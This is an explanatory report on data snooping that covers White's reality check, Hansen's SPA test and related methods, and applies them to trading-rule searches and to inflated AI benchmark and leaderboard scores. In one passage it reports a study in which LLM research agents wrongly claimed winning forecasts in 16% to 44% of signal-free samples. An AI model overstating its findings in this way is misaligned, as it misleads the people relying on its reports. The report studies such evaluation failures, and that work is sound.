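# Data snooping, White's reality check and the overfitting of AI benchmarks

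## What is data snooping, and why does the best of many models look better than it is?

Data snooping means using the same data more than once to choose or judge a model, so a good result may be luck. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (2000), by the econometrician Halbert White, gave the problem its standard formulation and proposed a test, which Peter Hansen refined in 2005. White wrote for forecasters of economic and financial series. AI developers do something similar when they score many models, or many versions of one model, on a fixed set of questions and report the highest score. Whether the test helps with AI benchmarks, and how much of the reported progress in AI is this kind of luck, depend on how the bias arises and how large it can get.

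White explains the mechanism with the example of a swindler who sends a free stock market newsletter to a large number of people. Half of the copies predict that the market will rise next week, and the other half that it will fall. Only the people who received the correct forecast get the next issue, which the swindler splits in the same way. If the first issue goes to 1,024 people, 32 of them will have seen five correct forecasts in a row after five weeks, and some may be willing to pay for a sixth. The record took no forecasting skill, but the 32 can't tell, because they don't know about the 992 people who received a wrong forecast. A researcher who searches through many forecasting models selects a successful record in the same way, usually in good faith, and is also the person misled by it.

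Economists met the problem early because they have only one history of prices and many people search it. They can't rerun the stock market of the 1920s the way a chemist can repeat an experiment that gave a suspicious result. Lo (1994), in *Data-Snooping Biases in Financial Analysis*, emphasized the number of studies that share the same datasets, because almost any pattern will turn up given enough attempts. White credits earlier work by Lo and MacKinlay (1990) with bringing the resulting biases to a wide audience.

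The concern is older still. In *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?*, Cowles (1933) examined 24 financial publications that had tried to predict the market between January 1928 and June 1932, and compared their results with 24 imaginary records of random trading. The best forecaster gained no more than the best random record did, according to a passage reproduced on the finance blog The Irrelevant Investor. Comparing the top forecaster with the average random record would have set far too easy a standard. In a 1944 follow-up, the most successful of 11 forecasters beat the random record by 6.02% a year and the worst did 5.62% worse than it, but Cowles discounted the top figure expressly because it was the best of 11. The winner may still have had some skill. When Cowles traced the same forecaster's record back to 1903, it was 3.3% a year ahead of holding the stocks in the Dow Jones industrial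 average, and he thought the success was not entirely accidental.

### Test sets, benchmarks and sampling error

In machine learning, the test set takes the place of the price history. Developers split their data in two, fit a model to the training set in any way they please, and then score it on the held-out test set. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) calls this split, together with the ranking of models that follows it, the field's "one simple trick". An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule used to compare AI models. MNIST, one of the best known, has 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) reprints a table of MNIST results that Yann LeCun, one of the benchmark's creators, kept on a personal website. In February 1999, the leading method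 misread 0.7% of the images and the next two misread 0.8%, a gap of roughly ten images.

White uses "benchmark" to mean the model that a new forecast has to beat, such as the strategy of buying and holding shares. From here on, this report calls that the "reference model" and uses "benchmark" to mean a test set. A "candidate" is any model, variant or setting that somebody scored during the search, whether or not the score was made public.

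A lead of ten images could be due to chance. The items in a benchmark are a sample from all the items its makers could have chosen, and every model would have scored slightly differently on a different sample. Statisticians call this variation sampling error and its typical size the standard error. If a model's true accuracy, the share it would get right over the whole supply of such items, is p, then the standard error of its score on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an error rate of 0.7% on 10,000 images, this is about 0.08 percentage points, so the leader of 1999 was little more than one standard error ahead.

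To judge whether a model's lead could be due to chance, a statistician starts from a null hypothesis, which here is the assumption that the candidate is truly no better than the reference model. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as good as the one observed. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence against the null hypothesis. The ordinary calculation assumes that the researcher chose the candidate before seeing any scores. If the researcher chose it because it scored highest, its p-value is too small. White's reality check corrects this by calculating a p-value for the search as a whole.

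### The best candidate and the highest score

*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) shows how badly the ordinary p-value can mislead, using the example of a public contest to predict 20 flips of a fair coin. A single guesser gets at least 18 right with probability 0.0002, so a sole entrant who did this would deserve attention. If 1,000 people guess independently, the probability that none of them reaches 18 is 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.82. That leaves a 0.18 chance that at least one person reaches 18 and appears able to predict coin flips. The top score in such a contest will most often be 17 out of 20, or 85%.

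The highest observed score can be higher than the true score of the best candidate. In the coin contest, that true score is 50%, since nobody can do better than chance. Møllersen and Holsbø complain that machine learning researchers report the highest observed score as the "state of the art", as if it were the best candidate's true score. Each guesser's score is a fair estimate of that guesser's ability, but picking the highest score introduces an upward bias. If the winner guessed 20 new flips, we would expect 10 correct guesses.

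When candidates differ in quality, the one with the highest observed score may not be the best. The usual measure, selection inflation (also known as the winner's curse), is therefore defined for whichever candidate scores highest. It is the expected amount by which that candidate's observed score exceeds its own true score because it was picked for scoring highest.

### The size of the inflation

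A simple case gives a usable formula. Suppose that K candidates are equally good and that their scores scatter around the common true score in a roughly normal, bell-shaped way. Let ρ be the correlation between any two candidates' scores, which is 0 if their luck is unrelated and 1 if their scores rise and fall in step. Then

selection inflation = standard error × √(1 − ρ) × m(K),

where m(K) is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution, one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

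The middle factor, which is the least obvious, comes from splitting each candidate's luck into two parts, as in *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026), for instance. Measured in standard errors, this luck is √ρ times a draw that all candidates share, plus √(1 − ρ) times a draw specific to that candidate. The shared draw includes effects such as a batch of items that happens to suit all the candidates. It raises or lowers every score equally, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins, and it averages out to zero over many possible test sets. Only the individual draws separate the candidates, and the largest of K such draws averages m(K). Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed more generally how to derive the behaviour of ranked, equally correlated normal variables from the independent case.

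Møllersen and Holsbø simulated 1,000 independent classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on a test set of 3,000 items. The average top score was 91.7%, close to the 91.8% that the formula predicts. When they raised the correlation between classifiers to 0.36, a figure they derived from the similarity of leading models on the image benchmark ImageNet, the average top score fell to 91.4%, again as the formula predicts. Selection can also hide real progress. They calculated that, in the independent case, a new classifier with a true accuracy of about 91.1%, which would ordinarily count as significantly better than 90%, has a 10% chance of matching the average top score of the 1,000 less accurate classifiers.

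Meta privately tested 27 variants of its model before it released Llama 4, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). If 27 variants of a model each have a true accuracy of 70% on a benchmark of 500 questions, the standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2.05 points. The expected maximum of 27 independent standard normal draws is about 2.0, so if the variants' scores are independent, the best score is inflated by an average of 4.1 points. The developer can then expect to report about 74% for a model that is no better than the other 26. If the scores correlate at 0.75, the factor √(1 − ρ) is one half and the inflation drops to about 2 points.

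The lower figure is more realistic for variants of a single model. Candidates tested on the same items tend to get the same ones wrong, so *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) treats positive correlation as the typical case. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.778 for models in one organisation's version series and 0.475 for models with different bases. A developer who tries 27 minor variants therefore gains less from luck than one who tries 27 unrelated systems of equal quality.

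With the same 500 questions and 70% accuracy, the formula gives these values for searches of different sizes:

| Equally good candidates (K) | Expected maximum, m(K) | Inflation if independent (points) | Inflation at correlation 0.75 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.6 | 3.3 |

The first ten candidates add more inflation than the next ninety, so even a modest search can inflate the best score, and a very large one is not proportionately worse. The inflation also scales with the standard error, which shrinks only with the square root of the number of benchmark items, so halving the inflation takes about four times as many items.

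The effect also appears on real leaderboards. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, randomly split the items of each of 14 language-model benchmarks into halves, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other, repeating this 200 times per benchmark. The top-ranked model's average score on the half used for ranking differed from its average score on the other half by a mean of 2.38 points across the benchmarks. Subtracting an estimate of the selection inflation cut the error to 0.73 points. Scores on half a benchmark have a larger standard error than scores on the whole, so the inflation in published scores should be about 1.4 times smaller than these splits suggest.

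The formula's assumption that all candidates are equally good also raises its estimate of the inflation. A candidate well below the leaders has almost no chance of winning by luck, so it adds almost nothing to the inflation. When Møllersen and Holsbø spread the true accuracies of their independent classifiers evenly over a range of 2.5 points, with the best still at 90%, the average top score exceeded 90% by 1.3 points instead of 1.7. Xu and colleagues estimated that the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks with 173 entries, was inflated by 0.9 points, less than half of what the formula gives for 27 closely related candidates of equal quality. The worked example best fits a developer choosing among near-identical variants, which are roughly equal in quality.

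All these calculations assume that the candidates were fixed before anyone looked at a score. Selection inflation comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores, and it arises even if the test items had no influence on how the candidates were built. Xu and colleagues list adaptive submissions and contamination among the biases that can add to it. In an adaptive search, earlier scores on the test data influence which candidates developers build next. Hardt and Recht prove that in the worst case the gap between observed and true score can then grow like √(K/n), whereas without adaptation it grows no faster than √(log K/n). Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data, and it can raise a model's score even when there were no other candidates to choose from.

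## How do White's reality check and Hansen's test work?

White's reality check uses the test data to estimate how large the best lead could have been by luck. Unlike the inflation formula, it doesn't need the candidates to be equally good or equally correlated.

### The null hypothesis and the algorithm

Let μ_k be candidate k's true advantage over the reference model, that is, the average advantage it would show over an unlimited supply of test items or time periods. The observed advantage d_k estimates μ_k from the n items or periods at hand. The null hypothesis that White tests is

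max(μ_1, …, μ_K) ≤ 0.

In words, even the best of the K candidates is truly no better than the reference model.

Suppose that the reference model and several candidates answer the same 500 questions. A candidate scores +1 on a question that it gets right and the reference model gets wrong, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. A candidate with 30 wins and 20 losses has d_k = 10/500 = 0.02, a lead of two percentage points. The test then runs as follows:

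1. Compute d_k for every candidate in the search, including the losers.
2. Take V, the largest value of √n·d_k.
3. Draw n items at random from the sample, with replacement, so that some items turn up several times and others not at all. Recompute every candidate's advantage on this one draw, and call the results d*_k.
4. Subtract d_k from each d*_k, multiply by √n, and take the largest value across the candidates. Call it V*.
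5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times (White suggests 500 or 1,000). The p-value is the share of the V* values that exceed V.

Step 4 subtracts d_k to isolate the effect of luck. The bootstrap treats the sample as the whole supply of items, so within it a candidate's "true" advantage is d_k. The difference d*_k − d_k is therefore due to luck alone, and is about the size of the gap between d_k and the unknown μ_k. If the candidate with a two-point lead leads by 3.5 points in one draw, the test counts only the extra 1.5 points. V* is the largest lead that luck alone produced in that draw.

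Subtracting d_k also amounts to assuming that every true advantage is exactly zero. The null hypothesis is broader, since it allows some or all of the candidates to be worse than the reference model. A worse candidate is less likely to come out ahead by luck, so lucky leads are largest when all the candidates equal the reference model. White calls this case "least favorable to the alternative". If V is too large to be luck even then, it is too large under any other version of the null hypothesis. This makes the test cautious, which is the starting point of Hansen's criticism.

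### Joint resampling and blocks

Step 3 uses the same draw of items for all the candidates. If the data are laid out in a table with a row for each item and a column for each candidate, the bootstrap draws whole rows. Two candidates that tend to fail on the same items will therefore still do so in the redrawn table. If the test drew items separately for each candidate, it would treat near-copies as independent attempts and overstate how high the best of them could score by luck.

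The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for multiple attempts, ignores these correlations. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of candidates, which is safe but can be far too strict. Testing 1,000 identical candidates amounts to a single attempt, yet the smallest p-value would have to be 0.00005 or less to be significant at the 5% level. The reality check would give the 1,000 candidates the same p-value as one alone. White used simulation because there is no general formula for the distribution of the largest of many correlated normal variables.

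A forecasting model's advantage today may be related to its advantage yesterday. Drawing single days at random would break that link and give a wrong estimate of how much the average varies. White therefore draws blocks of consecutive days, using the "stationary bootstrap" of Dimitris Politis and Joseph Romano. The procedure starts on a random day. At each step it jumps to a new random day with probability q and otherwise moves on to the next day, returning to the start of the series after the last day. The average block length is 1/q, or ten days when q = 0.1. With q = 1, every block is a single day, which is the ordinary bootstrap.

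### Extending someone else's search

Researchers can compute the reality check recursively, adding candidates one at a time and updating the running maximums. When they add candidate k, the new V is the larger of √n·d_k and the old V. For each bootstrap draw, the new V* is the larger of √n·(d*_k − d_k) and that draw's old V*.

A second team can therefore continue a first team's search without seeing any of its losing models. It needs V, the V* values, the test data, the reference model and, to redraw exactly the same items, the random number generator with its seed and settings. The V* values already reflect the losing models, so nobody has to store or publish those models' forecasts. White presents this as a way for competitors to build on each other's searches while keeping their models private, though it depends on each team entering every candidate it tried.

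A candidate that fails to beat the current leader can't lower the p-value, because it leaves V unchanged and may raise some of the V* values. A new leader raises V, which usually lowers the p-value, although a very small improvement may not offset any rise in the V* values. The order in which candidates are added affects the intermediate p-values but not the final one.

A long enough search could therefore keep the test from detecting a model that is truly better. White shows that for a fixed number of candidates, the p-value of a truly superior best model goes to zero as the data grow. If the list of candidates grows with the data, White offers only a heuristic argument that the same can hold, provided the list doesn't become too complex.

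### Forecasting the S&P 500

White's example concerns daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. White tested linear models that each used three of 29 indicators, covering all 3,654 combinations. The indicators were of the kind traders read off price charts, such as recent momentum and the gap between two moving averages. The reference model contained only a constant, so it forecast the same return regardless of the indicators, in line with a simple version of the theory that markets are efficient. The test period was 758 trading days, from June 1991 to May 1994.

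The best of the 3,654 models had a slightly lower squared forecasting error than the reference model. When White ran the bootstrap on that model as if it were the only one tested, he got a naive p-value of 0.107, which some researchers might have called borderline. The reality check gave a p-value of 0.367, so luck alone would produce a lead this large in more than a third of such searches.

White then scored the same models on how often they correctly predicted the direction of the market. The best one was right on 54.7% of days and the reference model on 50.8%, a difference of 30 days out of 758. The naive p-value was 0.0036, strong evidence by the usual standards, but the reality check's p-value was 0.204. White wrote of the naive figure, "Anyone relying on this would be seriously misled." White's proof doesn't strictly cover this second case, because the models' coefficients were estimated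 and a right-or-wrong score doesn't vary smoothly, as the proof requires. Simulations by Ryan Sullivan and White suggested that the test still works well in this case.

These numbers also show how much the correlation between candidates matters. Multiplying either naive p-value by 3,654 gives a number far above 1, so the Bonferroni correction would have found no evidence. If the candidates were independent and their scores equally variable, it would take about 63 of them to raise a naive p-value of 0.0036 to 0.204, and about four to raise 0.107 to 0.367. The conversion is rough, since the models' scores were not equally variable, but the 3,654 combinations of 29 overlapping indicators were clearly equivalent to far fewer independent attempts.

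### A century of trading rules

*Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1999) examined a harder case, in which the search had lasted decades and nobody had kept a record of it. It started from a 1992 study by William Brock, Josef Lakonishok and Blake LeBaron of 26 trading rules, such as buying when the price rises above its average over the past 50 days. All 26 beat staying out of the market when applied to the Dow Jones industrial average from 1897 to 1986. Brock and colleagues had not searched through thousands of rules themselves, but traders had, and the rules that reach textbooks tend to be those that would have worked in the past.

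Sullivan and colleagues therefore tried to reconstruct the list that the well-known rules might have come from. They took five families of rules from the trading literature and varied the settings of each, which gave 7,846 rules. The test can correct only for candidates on the list, so they checked that the list was much more varied than the original 26 rules. The returns of the 26 rules moved in about 11 substantially different ways, while those of a random sample of 500 rules, including the 26, moved in 196.

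They then applied all the rules to the Dow from 1897 to 1996 and to S&P 500 futures starting in 1984, and compared each rule with staying out of the market. They used 500 bootstrap draws, so the smallest nonzero p-value they could get was 0.002.

| Data | Best rule's return (% a year) | Naive p-value | Reality-check p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow, 1897–1986 | 18.7 | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
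| Dow, 1987–1996 | 14.4 | 0.004 | 0.341 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 9.4 | 0.042 | 0.908 |

For the first 90 years, the best rule easily passed the reality check. It bought when the Dow rose above its five-day average and sold when it fell below, and its record was too good to be that of the luckiest of 7,846 worthless rules. But an investor who picked this rule at the end of 1986 would have earned 2.8% a year over the next decade, with a p-value of 0.322. In the later data, some other rule always did well in hindsight, but under the reality check, luck in a search of that size could explain its success. The best rule for the Dow in 1987–1996 made only six trades in ten years.

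Sullivan and colleagues considered three explanations for the reversal. The first was that the later decade was unusual, especially as it included the crash of October 1987, but leaving out that year did not change the conclusion. The second was that the true search covered more than 7,846 rules, which would make the early p-values too small. They thought this unlikely because the missing rules would have to behave very differently from the listed ones without being much more profitable than the best of them. The third was that the rule really worked for most of the century and stopped working as computing and trading became cheaper. They found that this fitted well with what had happened to the markets, and it seems the most plausible of the three.

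If so, the reality check was right about 1897–1986, but its result was of little use to an investor in 1987. The test can rule out luck in the choice of a model on a given set of data, but it can't show that the model's advantage will last when conditions change, or even that anyone could have profited from it at the time. The five-day rule required about 63 trades a year over the full century, and a cost of 0.27% per trade would have erased its gains. Acting on each signal a day late, in case some closing prices were out of date, cut the best available return from 17.2% to 7.8% a year. That return was still statistically significant, but when the researchers ranked the delayed rules by return per unit of risk, the best one had a reality-check p-value of 0.26.

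### Hansen's two changes

In 2005 Hansen pointed out that poor candidates can weaken the evidence for a good one in White's test. Step 4 subtracts d_k from every candidate's resampled advantage, however far the candidate is behind the reference model. The test therefore treats a very poor model as if it were as good as the reference model, and the poor model is as likely to produce a large V* as one that really is as good. By adding enough very poor models to the list, a researcher can push the p-value of a good one towards 1.

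A second weakness is that V compares raw advantages, although some candidates' scores are much noisier than others'. Suppose candidate A leads the reference model by 2 points with a standard error of 1 point, and candidate B ties with the reference model but has a standard error of 4 points. If their errors are independent, B exceeds 2 points in 31% of the bootstrap draws, and the reality check gives a p-value of 0.32. B's noise accounts for almost all of that p-value, even though B did no better than the reference model.

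Hansen's SPA test (the letters stand for superior predictive ability) deals with the noise by dividing each advantage by its estimated standard error. Write z_k for the result. The test statistic is

T = max(0, z_1, …, z_K),

and the test divides the resampled advantages by the same standard errors before taking their maximum. B's luck now counts on the same scale as A's, and the p-value in the example falls from 0.32 to 0.045.

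To deal with hopeless candidates, Hansen changed the subtraction in step 4. If z_k is above a cut-off of

−√(2 log log n),

where log is the natural logarithm, the test subtracts d_k as before. A candidate at or below the cut-off keeps its own negative average, so its resampled advantages scatter around that average and rarely get anywhere near the lead. The rest of the procedure is the same, and the p-value is the share of resampled maxima above T.

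The cut-off comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem in probability that describes how far an average can stray from its true value as data accumulate. As n grows, the probability that a candidate truly equal to the reference model falls below the cut-off goes to zero. For a candidate that is truly worse, z_k falls roughly in proportion to √n and must eventually end up below the cut-off. With 500 items the cut-off is −1.91, and a candidate that truly equals the reference model has about a 3% chance of landing below it.

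Poor candidates can greatly raise the reality check's p-value. Suppose 27 candidates are tested on 500 items, and their advantages over the reference model are independent with equal variances. The leader has z = 2.0, and the other 26 are far below the SPA test's threshold of −1.91. Judged alone, the leader would have a p-value of 0.023. The reality check treats all 27 as equal to the reference model, so its p-value is the probability that the largest of 27 standard normal draws exceeds 2.0, which is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 0.46. In the SPA test, the 26 poor candidates have practically no chance of reaching 2.0, so the p-value is about 0.02. To be significant at the 5% level, the leader would need a z of about 2.9 in the reality check and about 1.64 in the SPA test. Because the variances are equal, the SPA test's division by standard errors does not contribute to this difference.

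The cut-off is sharp, though, and candidates just above it count in full. If the other 26 had z = −1 instead, the SPA test would treat them all as equal to the reference model, and its p-value would also be 0.46. Hansen therefore suggested computing two further p-values as bounds. The upper bound treats every candidate as equal to the reference model, while the lower bound lets every candidate with a negative observed advantage keep its own average. In this example the bounds are 0.46 and 0.06, so the verdict depends on how one treats the weaker candidates.

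### Finding all the good candidates

Neither test identifies every candidate that beats the reference model. *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping* (Romano and Wolf, 2005) does this by repeating a modified reality check. Each round accepts every candidate whose lead exceeds a common threshold, then sets a new, usually lower threshold for the remaining candidates, until no more pass. In large samples, the probability of wrongly accepting even one candidate stays below a chosen level, such as 5%.

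All these methods need a reference model, and sometimes there is no natural one. The model confidence set, which Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published in 2011, doesn't need one. It starts with all the candidates and tests whether they are equally good. If the test rejects that, the procedure drops the worst model and tests the rest again, stopping when the test no longer rejects. The remaining models include the best one with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. When the data are too noisy to separate the candidates, most of them stay in the set.

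## Can these tests be applied to AI models chosen on a fixed benchmark?

White expected the reality check to work outside time series and wrote that it applies directly to scores on held-out data. His example was a neural network whose complexity a researcher had chosen based on its performance on held-out data. The researcher can use the test to check whether this network truly improves on a simpler reference model, such as one with no hidden units (the intermediate steps between a network's inputs and its output).

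An AI developer who picks the variant with the best benchmark score makes the same kind of choice. White did not discuss AI leaderboards, so the following correspondence extends his remark:

| Trading | AI benchmark |
|---|---|
| A trading day | A test item |
| A trading rule | A model, or one variant, prompt or setting |
| Buying and holding shares | The previous best model |
| A day's return above buy-and-hold | A win, loss or tie on one item |
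| A block of consecutive days | A group of related items |

White's reality check is in some ways easier to apply to AI benchmarks than to forecasts. White's proof does not cover right-or-wrong scores when a model's coefficients are estimated during the test. A finished AI model's parameters stay fixed, so this limitation does not apply. Test items also have no time order, so the bootstrap can usually draw them one at a time. If several questions share a text or a subject, it should draw them as a group.

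The reference model needs more care. Buy-and-hold was an obvious standard before anyone looked at the data, but the previous best model was usually chosen for its score on the same items. Selection has inflated that score somewhat, and a new candidate has to beat the inflated score, so the test is harder to pass and errs on the side of caution.

### Where researchers cite White and Hansen

The clear cases are in finance, where AI systems now do much of the searching. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 91 papers on trading with large language models (LLMs), 75 of which tested a trading method. Only seven of the 75 adjusted a result for the size of the search, with a reality check or another method. Another 23 reported a number of trials, but 13 of those counted repeated runs of a single configuration, which measure how much one candidate's result varies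 rather than how many candidates there were.

Other papers cite the tests without running them. Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, study whether extra reasoning improves LLM trading. They mention Hansen's test as background but correct only for a few comparisons planned in advance. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) describes both tests but uses a different correction.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) cites White and shows why data snooping matters when an AI agent both runs the search and judges the result. Four agents looked for predictors in simulated monthly returns. In 110 samples with no signal, they wrongly claimed 16% to 44% of the time that they had a forecast that would beat the historical average, compared with 8% for a conventional test corrected for multiple attempts. Liu then told three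 of the agents to claim success only at the 5% significance level after accounting for everything they had tried. Their false-positive rates fell to between 0% and 3%, but they also missed many more real signals.

The candidates in these studies are trading strategies and forecasts. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* uses a closely related test of the largest lead for AI leaderboards. It bases the test on Charles Dunnett's 1955 method for comparing several treatments with one control, and cites neither White nor Hansen.

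### Hidden candidates

Both tests need the results of every candidate. Nikolopoulos (2026) objects in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* that in modern machine learning even the number of candidates is often unclear. A developer may remember how many models it trained but not how many prompts, settings and intermediate versions it scored.

A developer can solve this for its own searches by recording every trial automatically. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built a system in which an LLM can test trading strategies only through a channel that logs each attempt. The system scores strategies by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the variability of returns. It compares the best strategy's score with a threshold equal to the spread of the trials' Sharpe ratios times an approximation to m(K), the factor in the formula for selection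 inflation. In one search of 102 trials, the best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 and the threshold was 1.21. The confidence that its true Sharpe ratio exceeded the threshold was 0.86, below the required 0.95. On later data, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18.

Outsiders see only what a developer publishes. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, studied this problem on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers and the votes produce a chess-style rating. Some companies could test variants privately and publish only the best, as Meta did after testing 27 variants. In the paper's simulations, choosing the best of ten variants raised the top rating by about 100 points, enough to win roughly 64% of votes against an otherwise equal model. The researchers also entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of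 1,052 and 1,069.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that variants differ in quality, so releasing the best one is partly a real improvement. That is fair, though quality can't explain the 17-point gap between the identical copies. LMArena also argued that new votes after release soon remove any luck from the rating. This doesn't apply to a fixed benchmark, where a released model keeps the score it earned on the same items.

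Chen Yang and Jun Chen, who wrote *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, take the published lead as given and ask how many hidden variants it could survive. They divide the lead by its standard error to get z, and make White's worst-case assumption that every variant is exactly as good as the rival model. If the variants' leads are independent, the 5% threshold c for the best of K satisfies

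Φ(c)^K = 0.95,

where Φ(c) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below c. For a single model, c is 1.645. For 27 variants, Φ(c) must be 0.95^(1/27), or 0.9981, which gives a threshold of 2.90.

The leads of related variants are correlated. If r is the correlation between any two leads, the probability that the largest z exceeds c is

1 − E[Φ((c − √r·H)/√(1 − r))^K],

where H is a standard normal draw that all the leads share and E is the average over H. The correlation between leads differs from the correlation between scores, because every lead subtracts the same rival's score. When the variants' scores correlate with the rival's at 0.5, which is about what Yang and Chen measured between organisations, the two happen to be equal. The thresholds for 27 variants are then:

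| Correlation between variants | Threshold for z | Equivalent number of independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0 | 2.90 | 27 |

On a benchmark of 500 questions with accuracy around 70%, the standard error of a model's lead is about two points. A single model's lead would need to be 3.4 points to be statistically significant, and the lead of the best of 27 variants that correlate at 0.56 would need to be 5.5.

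The result depends on a correlation that outsiders can't observe and that is easy to measure wrongly. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small model and scored them on two benchmarks, MMLU with 14,042 questions and GSM8K with 1,319. With all the questions pooled, the versions correlated at about 0.9. But a leaderboard that averages the two benchmark scores weights them equally, so most of the sampling error comes from GSM8K, which is smaller and on which the versions differed more. The correlation between average scores was only 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when the researchers resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, so the correlation depends as much on what is resampled as on which models are compared.

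They then audited the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models by their average score on six benchmarks. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models from different organisations, 391 had a z below 1.645, the threshold for a single model with no hidden variants. The median z was 0.17. A difference of one place is therefore almost no evidence that the higher-ranked model is better. This doesn't make the whole ranking meaningless, because neighbours on a list of 395 models are bound to have close scores.

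The few leads that passed might not pass once hidden selection is taken into account. The top model had a z of 2.61. With 27 hidden variants, its lead would still pass only if those variants correlated at 0.69 or more, or at 0.85 or more after allowing for error in the estimated inputs. The third-ranked model had a z of 1.81, which would not pass with even three hidden variants, and resampling whole MMLU subjects reduced it to 1.61.

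Disclosure would remove much of this guesswork. An organiser with every variant's answers could run the reality check or the SPA test directly. A developer that wants to keep its losing variants private could use White's recursive form. Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboard organisers ask each developer for the number of candidates and a record of how it fixed the list before seeing any scores.

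### Adaptive searches

Even a complete list of candidates may not be enough. White's theory covers a finite list, and his instructions are for a researcher who has already specified how to generate it. AI developers, however, usually look at the scores and then decide what to try next.

Suppose a developer submits 101 sheets of random answers to a benchmark of 500 yes-or-no questions and learns only each sheet's total score. The best sheet will get about 56% right. The developer then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half, and answers each question by a majority vote of all 101 sheets. Each sheet is now right slightly more than half the time, and the vote combines these small advantages into a score of about 64%. On new questions the method would get 50%.

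The reality check would miss this. The combined sheet scores about 4.5 standard errors above a reference model that also guesses and gets half the questions right. If the test treats the combined sheet as the 102nd candidate on a fixed list, the p-value will be below 0.001. The bootstrap redraws the questions but leaves the combined sheet's answers unchanged, so it doesn't reproduce the effect of earlier scores on those answers.

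In principle, the test could include every candidate the search might have reached. This is feasible when a developer chooses among 1,000 prewritten prompts, but not when the developer can change the training data, the code and the prompt after seeing each score.

In 2015, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, which limits what each score reveals about the held-out data. It compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst sees only the training score and learns almost nothing about the held-out items. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst sees the held-out score with random noise added, but this can happen only a limited number of times. In one simulation with random labels, where the true accuracy was 50%, an ordinary held-out set that the analyst had also used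 to choose variables showed an accuracy of over 60%, while the reusable holdout stayed near 50%.

In the same year, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a simpler rule for competitions, the Ladder. A new submission gets a score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin; otherwise its developer sees the previous best again. Small lucky gains therefore give no guidance for the next attempt. Blum and Hardt proved that, with K submissions and n test items, the error in the best published score grows no faster than (log(Kn)/n)^(1/3), even in an adaptive search. For 100 submissions and 500 items this expression is 0.28, too loose to be a useful guarantee, but the bound barely rises with further submissions. Both methods require an organiser who controls the feedback, so they can't protect a public benchmark that developers can score on their own computers as often as they like.

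Another remedy is to end the search, freeze the candidates and score them on data that the search never used. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trading research system that allows only one look at its final data. An LLM proposed an options-trading rule that had Sharpe ratios of 2.94 and 3.34 in the first two stages. The system rejected the rule after its Sharpe ratio was only 0.26 in the final stage.

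In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Yang Xu, Jiefu Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted this idea to AI benchmarks in a method called SIREN. After a developer has finished tuning a model's prompts or surrounding program, SIREN takes a frozen shortlist of candidates and a separate pool of test items. It splits the pool many times. In each split, it uses one part to weight the candidates, giving higher scorers more weight, and the other part to measure the weighted performance. It then averages the results over the splits and uses a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty from both the final scoring and the choice of weights.

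The method does not correct the scores from the original search, and its guarantees are conditional on the finished shortlist. In the main experiments, a candidate that scored 80% would receive only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scored 70%, so the number that the method reports is close to an average over the shortlist. Most developers release the top candidate, but the theory covers that choice only under additional conditions. A developer with enough fresh items could instead pick one candidate and test it once.

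### Contamination

Fresh items help only if they are also new to the model. Suppose a model and its rival both have a true accuracy of 70%, but the model's training data contained 100 of the 500 test questions. If it answers all 100 correctly, its expected score is 76%. The six-point lead gives a z of about 2.8, enough to pass the threshold for 27 variants that correlate at 0.56.

Resampling can't reveal contamination. About a fifth of the questions in each bootstrap draw will be ones the model has seen, so the lead persists from draw to draw and looks like real ability. The test measures how much the lead would vary with a different selection of such items, and it assumes that the items represent the wider supply, which is false when they are contaminated. If the rival has seen the same questions, part of the advantage cancels out, so comparisons between variants with the same training data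 are safer than comparisons between different companies' models.

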